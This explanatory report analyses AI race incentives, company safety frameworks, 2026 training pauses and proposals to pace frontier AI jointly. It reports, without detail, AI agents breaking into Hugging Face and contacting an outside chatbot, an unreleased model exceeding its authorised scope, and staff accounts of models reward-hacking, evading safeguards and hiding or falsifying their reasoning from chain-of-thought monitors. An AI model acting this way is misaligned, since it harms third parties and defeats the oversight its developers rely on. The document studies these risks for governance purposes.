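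AI companies also share less of the damage from one another's accidents. Waymo kept operating after the Uber and Cruise crashes. A worse disaster might lead governments to restrict every frontier developer, and a company that expects this has a reason to care how its rivals behave. But if it expects the public to blame only the company responsible, it may see a rival's accident more as an opportunity.

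In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held the meeting Barrat wanted, bringing AI researchers to Asilomar to draw up 23 principles. One principle calls on AI developers to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. The signers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. The principles did not assign precautions to levels of risk, and no funder could enforce them. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* describes a 2008 essay in which Berg doubted that such a conference could succeed again.

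### Proposals to copy these bodies

Most recent proposals draw on regulators as well as voluntary bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that treats the NRC and the FAA as possible models, and several of the researchers it covers want a single outside body to audit AI companies or respond to incidents. The paper describes this group of proposals as quite optimistic.

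*Beyond Training* (2026) draws on Chatzipanagiotis's argument that Europe should separate the reporting of AI incidents from legal liability and create independent investigators. In American aviation, the airlines operate the planes, the FAA regulates them and the NTSB investigates crashes. *Beyond Training* warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack lacked this independence, because Wijk and colleagues had to agree its scope with OpenAI.

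Separating reports from liability could also hurt families who sue an AI company, because they need evidence of what it knew, and a broad promise of confidentiality could help the company hide it. Aviation limits this danger by protecting a person who reports an honest mistake while still investigating accidents in public. An AI scheme that gave the whole company immunity would lose this safeguard.

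Other proposals focus on insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it, now about $16 billion. If one reactor's own insurance runs out, the owners of all the others must contribute.

A shared fund like this would give AI companies a reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for a rival's accident. But the fund alone could encourage a company to be careless, since the others would share the cost of its accidents. The nuclear insurer reduces that problem by charging badly run plants more, which requires inspectors whose grades it trusts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that insurance works poorly for rare disasters and for harm that is widely spread or hard to trace.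 Insurance would therefore work better for break-ins by AI agents than for the deaths that families attribute to ChatGPT.

### Do accidents produce good rules?

A limited AI disaster might not frighten companies and governments into cooperating, although some people expect it to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of two competitors to explain why. In an example of the model, whichever company builds AGI has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each company loses 50. The winner can expect to gain 85 and the loser to lose 5, a difference of 90. If an accident convinces them that each would lose 500 in a disaster, the winner can expect to gain 40 and the loser to lose 50. Both are worse off, but the difference is still 90, so each has as much reason to win as before.

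The warning can even speed up the race if each company believes its rival would be more dangerous. If each puts its own risk of disaster at 10 per cent and its rival's at 20 per cent, increasing the loss from a disaster from 50 to 500 raises the advantage of building AGI first from 95 to 140. This result assumes that one of them will build AGI anyway, which rules out the joint slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh found possible when the danger is high. The paper also accepts that an accident would matter if it led to new liability rules, which is close to what happened in nuclear power.

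Disasters do not automatically lead to reform. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they drew attention but that change depended heavily on whether organised groups had a policy ready. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over oil pollution law, partly because bills already existed. After the Uber crash, Arizona barely changed its rules, while Pennsylvania wrote new guidance within months.

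Even when an accident leads to new rules, they can take years. A fire damaged the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, and federal regulators issued new fire rules in 1980. Such rules can also have harmful side effects. Stricter nuclear regulation after 1979 raised the cost of new reactors, and where utilities burned coal instead, the air pollution killed people.

Reforms can weaken as memories of an accident fade. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, but Camacho reported in April 2026 that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join. The White House ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is using the need to power AI in a supposed arms race to justify looser nuclear regulation, and that looser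 regulation could expose the public to more radiation.

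## Company promises to pause

After Three Mile Island, American utilities accepted inspections together, so none had to be stricter than the rest. But AI companies have mostly made safety promises one at a time, while their competitors kept developing AI.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made the most far-reaching promise in its 2018 charter, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. It feared that the last stage before AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

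This would reduce the number of racers, which lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. But in that model, fewer racers also means less computing power, whereas OpenAI might have lent its computing power to the other project.

The promise depends on OpenAI deciding that a competitor deserves its help. According to Jacob Coxon, people at Anthropic raced because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If people at OpenAI likewise believe that nobody else, including Anthropic, would act responsibly, no rival will qualify. A rival would also have to show OpenAI enough of its work to prove that it was close. There is no public record of any company asking for that help.

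OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the clause as one of several protections against bad incentives. Another was a cap on investors' returns, which the company removed when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026, it omitted the promise to step aside from a new set of principles, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise.

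### How a safety framework works

The charter covers a single moment near the end of a race, while safety frameworks cover the years before it. Companies write these frameworks in advance so that the decision to stop doesn't depend on how people feel just before a launch. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it rewrote its own.

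A framework consists mainly of if-then commitments. If a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help with a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew what such models could do.

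OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tests whether a model's abilities have reached a level called High or a more dangerous level called Critical. In hacking, a model is High if it can, for example, carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

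OpenAI wrote these rules to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The deaths that families attribute to GPT-4o fall far below that threshold, so OpenAI could have followed the framework perfectly without preventing them.

OpenAI also judges its own compliance. Its leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, and can make it without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders may test a model if OpenAI thinks it needs their help, but nobody outside the company is given the power to check that it has kept its word.

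Even an honest company can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that passes these tests may still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Laboratory trials can give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

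### Three versions of the promise

The table sets out what each company promised and how a careless rival affects the promise.

| Document | When the company must stop | If a rival carries on without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | When its AI outgrows its ability to follow the required safety procedures | No general exception |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When a model is Critical and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" |
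| Anthropic, February 2026 | When it has a significant lead, or when all its close rivals are demonstrably safe | No promise to stop |

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was less direct than commonly thought. It said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, interprets this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

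Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with one set of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever others do and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

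Anthropic's other reasons were that Washington had turned against regulation and that some of the strictest safeguards might be beyond any private company. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that promised to wait for such protection would have to stop indefinitely, even if it had no competitors.

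Competition was still part of the decision, by Anthropic's own account. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic thus openly cited competition as a reason for weakening a safety rule, whereas outsiders had to infer the influence of rivals in the Uber and OpenAI accidents from dates and leaked documents.

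That only partly supports Barrat's claim that competition reduces safety work, because a company can weaken a promise without doing less of that work. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and took on new duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

However, the new policy leaves a large gap, because Anthropic promises no delay in a close race with one careless competitor, the race Barrat feared. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, until it loses its lead, or if every close competitor has shown that its own models are safe, until Anthropic can match them. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this added no commitment, since any company has that freedom.

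The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded safety promises from AI companies are worthless. A fairer criticism may be that Anthropic's board could always change the promise by a vote. A rival has little reason to slow down in return if a company can rewrite its promise just before it becomes hard to keep.

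OpenAI's exception for careless rivals is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. But to relax its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

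OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards achieve less once someone else has released an equally dangerous system. But if several companies reason this way, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a careless company's model makes 100 serious cyberattacks possible each year, and every other company that relaxes its safeguards adds five more. Each can say that five is a small addition to 100, but ten such companies would add 50. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective limits this only partly, because the other companies only have to be safer than the least careful one. There is no public record of OpenAI using the exception, and in 2026 it made its requirements stricter.

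### When companies did stop

Companies paused several kinds of work in 2026. Some pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Another affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Before or after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied; some work was still on hold on 18 August | After the Hugging Face break-in |
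| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | After the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | After the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic | Hacking evaluations with outside parties, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Announced a month after it disclosed three break-ins |
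| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | No end date announced | After an agent contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | Before any reported harm from that model |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks | Unrelated to any incident, according to Anthropic |

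Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the August pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the break-in as one of two causes. The other was early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also says the company paused training for two weeks after the break-in to strengthen the systems in which it trains models. These precautions came too late to protect Hugging Face, but they may have prevented something worse.

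Astra was also the first real test of the promise to halt development at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Staff said that week that they were slowing down tests while they improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August OpenAI had paused much of the work, but some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. In a single announcement on 1 September, it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

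Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The company had promised to halt until it specified adequate safeguards, and it could say that it did so within weeks. But it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. OpenAI therefore wrote the safeguards for Astra and decided whether they were sufficient while preparing to launch the model.

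OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company can stop before harm happens. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, still named it as a model the company was holding back. A competitor would have had no obvious way to discover the fault, so OpenAI could have released the model and hoped the fault caused no harm.

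But shelving a release doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the company can keep using the model to help develop its successor. It also doesn't prevent accidents with models that were never meant for release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Pauses in training and testing matter more for preventing those accidents.

Rivals' behaviour during the pauses is hard to judge. According to a Greek report on a proposal by OpenAI, the company later complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards, and Anthropic told TechCrunch that its own six-week delay was unrelated to security incidents. Both companies held back some work in the summer of 2026, but neither knew in advance that the other would. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the same limit on all three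 would achieve, and only if it lasts for the whole period, which is much longer than a two-week pause.

### What it costs to wait

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, though the company doesn't seem to have quantified this. Safeguards cost money even when training continues. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to improve its own models.

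The revenue that a pause could put at risk has grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported, also citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic makes about $7.5 billion in sales every six weeks. A six-week delay in pretraining would cost much less, because customers keep paying for existing models, but a company that falls behind may lose some customers permanently.

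Investors have bet on continued growth. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years. Mills argues that the leading laboratories will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

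Anthropic's Nasdaq-listed shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which cited Yahoo Finance. Axios published a report about safety fears at the company the same day, but one morning's trading is not enough to establish that the report caused the fall.

Investors in a listed company react to a delay within hours, which could make its managers less willing to announce one. Being listed could also strengthen some promises, since shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about a serious risk. But a lawyer worried about such suits might advise the company to promise less.

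### Staff doubts about unreleased models

The 24 November report was *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

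Their fears had two technical causes. First, models trained by reinforcement learning get better at finding ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly, including getting around safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said some of the most advanced models now hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, a company could run a thorough safety test and still get a falsely reassuring result.

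An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if only the company's own staff use it, and that Anthropic might accept a loss to itself by delaying or withholding its work. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson disputed that the models are hard to control.

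The sources' anonymity limits what a reader can conclude, though they would have good reason for it if they feared for their jobs. Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff, and Mills did not say how many of them worked at each company, or at either one. Alarmed people may also be more willing than satisfied colleagues to talk to a reporter. No outsider can examine the tests they described. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and IBTimes UK noted that her article included no direct response from executives.

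Statements on the record match some of what the sources said. Six days earlier, OpenAI had written that it could not yet fully rely on alignment, the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend, and therefore depended heavily on sealed-off computers during research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills in September that people at the companies kept asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" The worry is therefore probably real and fairly common, but these statements can't show how dangerous the models are.

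### What the promises have achieved

Safety frameworks have changed what companies do. Anthropic says that having to meet its ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop more accurate filters against chemical and biological weapons, and some competitors have since built similar ones. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, in which a company's safety measures put pressure on its rivals to match them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. But it also found that most such risk management was still voluntary and that there was limited evidence about how well it works in practice.

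The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute chose the questions, and the grades came before Anthropic's new policy and the pauses of 2026, one of which might have raised the grades and the other lowered them.

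The promises have been poor predictors of when companies pause. There is no sign that Anthropic ever paused training under its 2023 promise, but it held back work at least twice in the nine months after dropping that promise. OpenAI paused in August partly because a model had come close to a threshold in its framework, but also because its agents had broken into another company. Managers seem to have responded at least as much to a serious accident or a frightening test result as to their earlier written commitments.

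So a company can stop while its rivals continue, at least for a few weeks. But it has not yet shown that it can bind itself to stop when a long pause might make it fall behind. Anthropic's new policy provides for outside experts to review some of its risk reports, though as of February 2026 its models did not yet require this. The reviewers can publish their disagreements with the company, but they can't stop a model.

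## Proposals for rival laboratories to limit their pace together

A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a rival that carries on. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies therefore began to propose limits that would slow all the companies at once. In July, 1,293 employees signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, one of the signers, used the phrase for his own plan in September. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure a limit.

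A joint limit needs something to measure, someone to check the measurements, and a condition under which laboratories may go further. Amodei said the most about checking, while Pachocki said the most about measurement.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast of a catastrophic accident is his own judgement.

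He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each company gives outside assessors, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
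- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. No company could trust a rival's promise to slow down without the evaluators, although they don't slow anyone down themselves. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time.

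OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them wouldn't necessarily slow the race, and neither would OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

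On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI. Three cover risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Under the other two, which concern pace, authorities could block a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities, and a company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

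Anthropic began a 14-day version by itself, with an exemption for safety and security research. Suppose a company normally takes 120 days to get from one model to the next. A 14-day wait would add 12 per cent to that time, and a 90-day wait would add 75 per cent. If AI research assistants later cut the 120 days to 30, the 14-day wait would add 47 per cent and the 90-day wait would add 300 per cent. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when AI is improving itself fastest. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

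### What perplexity measures

Pachocki wanted companies to limit the models themselves, and on 22 November he proposed a metric in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they split into tokens (words or parts of words). The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To test it, developers record the probability it gives to each actual next token in text they kept out of its training.

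For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the calculation is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Here is an invented example in which two models predict the end of the sentence "Before bed she locked the front door".

| Next token | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| locked | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| front | 0.40 | 0.40 |
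| door | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 2.24 | 1.93 |

Model B scores lower, which is better, because it gave "door" a higher probability. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI normally keeps such scores secret. The ones it published are log-perplexities measured on a fixed sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts them by assuming, as is usual, that OpenAI used natural logarithms. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the right tokens.

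| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| One 2026 model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
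| Next range of concern | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | About 50% | Unknown |

The steps look small for such large changes in ability. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Researchers can therefore use the measure as a sign that a new ability may be coming, but not to tell whether it will be dangerous.

### A limit and a condition for lifting it

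Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expected current methods of checking models to become less effective as models improved. He also warned that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

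For example, companies might agree to pretrain no model below a log-perplexity of 0.72 (the numbers here are invented). A company at 0.74 could train a slightly better model but would have to stop at 0.72. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a new monitor, and independent testers would plant 1,000 examples of deceptive behaviour for it to find. Once it caught 990 of them, every company could continue to the next limit.

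Pachocki gave no such numbers. Reuters noted that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Some of his colleagues said OpenAI had not yet made a specific proposal.

One advantage of limiting the score is that better algorithms can't get round it, as they can with a cap on computing power. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every year, a company under a fixed cap could after three years train a model that would once have needed eight times as much. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made a similar point in a personal comment. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure for limits of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,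 quotes both. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

### Weaknesses of the measure

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −800 for each. If the first company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their scores are 0.80 and 0.64. Under a limit of 0.72, the second company would have to stop, although its model is no better.

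Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless version of the limit would restrain OpenAI's main rival first. OpenAI staff answered that the scores are easy to adjust, and they are right that dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would do this. Choosing the test text is harder, because companies train on different mixtures of data and a model that has seen more code will predict code better. OpenAI can hardly send its private code to competitors, so an outside body would probably have to keep a secret test text and run every model on it.

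Perplexity also doesn't capture the gains from what companies do after pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz says GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore hardly have restricted GPT-5.2, which is far more capable. Other measurements could fill this gap, but Pachocki didn't name any.

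*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a better score doesn't guarantee more correct answers. In a hypothetical example, one model answers nine of ten yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99.9 per cent sure, while another gets eight right and is always 80 per cent sure. Their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.50. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score, because the formula heavily penalises confident mistakes.

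Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily cheat by making its score worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. His more basic objection was that researchers could keep discovering better methods while waiting at the limit. They could then leap ahead when it lifted, or a Chinese rival could steal the discoveries. He preferred caps on computing power, and after that enforced delays before companies use new models. He also doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume, so a temporary limit could last for many years.

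Finally, some of what people write is unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in score will mean larger gains in ability, so later limits would have to be closer together and small measurement errors would matter more.

### The White House Accord

The agreement that companies did sign in 2026 put no limit on pace. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it has four layers:

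- internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and how they behave, including in hacking and in biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't require anyone to publish the audits, and it leaves open whether the steps should later become law.

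Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race because a company that obeys it still gains as much as before by arriving first. In his model, audits could reduce the danger by making safety research more productive, but the companies would respond by going faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept their original speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they would speed up by raising the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability would fall only to 66 per cent.

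The argument holds only if auditors can't stop anything, because an auditor who could refuse permission for a training run would directly affect speed even without a formal limit. Gan also doesn't model how well the monitoring would work. The Accord may be more useful as a place to negotiate. Altman suggested that the companies discuss perplexity as part of the standards they had promised to set.

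### Competition law

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop a product more slowly could be one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled that year without admitting the allegation.

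Unlike the carmakers, who were accused of slowing something that protected people, AI companies would be slowing something dangerous. But their good intentions may not make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

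Antitrust law allows some agreements between rivals. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standards work get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks his model supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, though it doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. He also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the regular meetings under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

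The safest solution is for the government to set the limit, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. Rivals are generally free to lobby together for such a law. Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support, but Trump refused to slow down, declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

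### Developers outside the agreement

A limit that binds only American companies can last only as long as their lead. Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of that size, and a year's delay could use up all of it.

Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead through tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is more secure than Amodei does, especially if Chinese developers would have to advance the frontier themselves instead of following it.

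Open-weight models are harder to deal with because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and nobody can recall the published weights. If such developers were nine months behind, companies waiting at a common limit would have at most nine months before an equally capable model was freely available. They could use that time to prepare defences, but they couldn't stop others from getting the same capability. A lasting limit would have to bind open-weight developers too, or restrict their supply of chips.

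Rendall and colleagues give a different response to the fear of China, arguing that the United States might lose a race anyway, that the race could provoke a war, and that whoever won could lose control of the technology. They also say that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States could be creating the competitor it fears by racing. But China's intentions could change, and its behaviour while behind is weak evidence of what it would do with a chance to lead.

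The third step of Amodei's plan also contains a tension, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for reporting AI incidents and what it called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Axios and Reuters. Beijing called the second an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the incident channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI.

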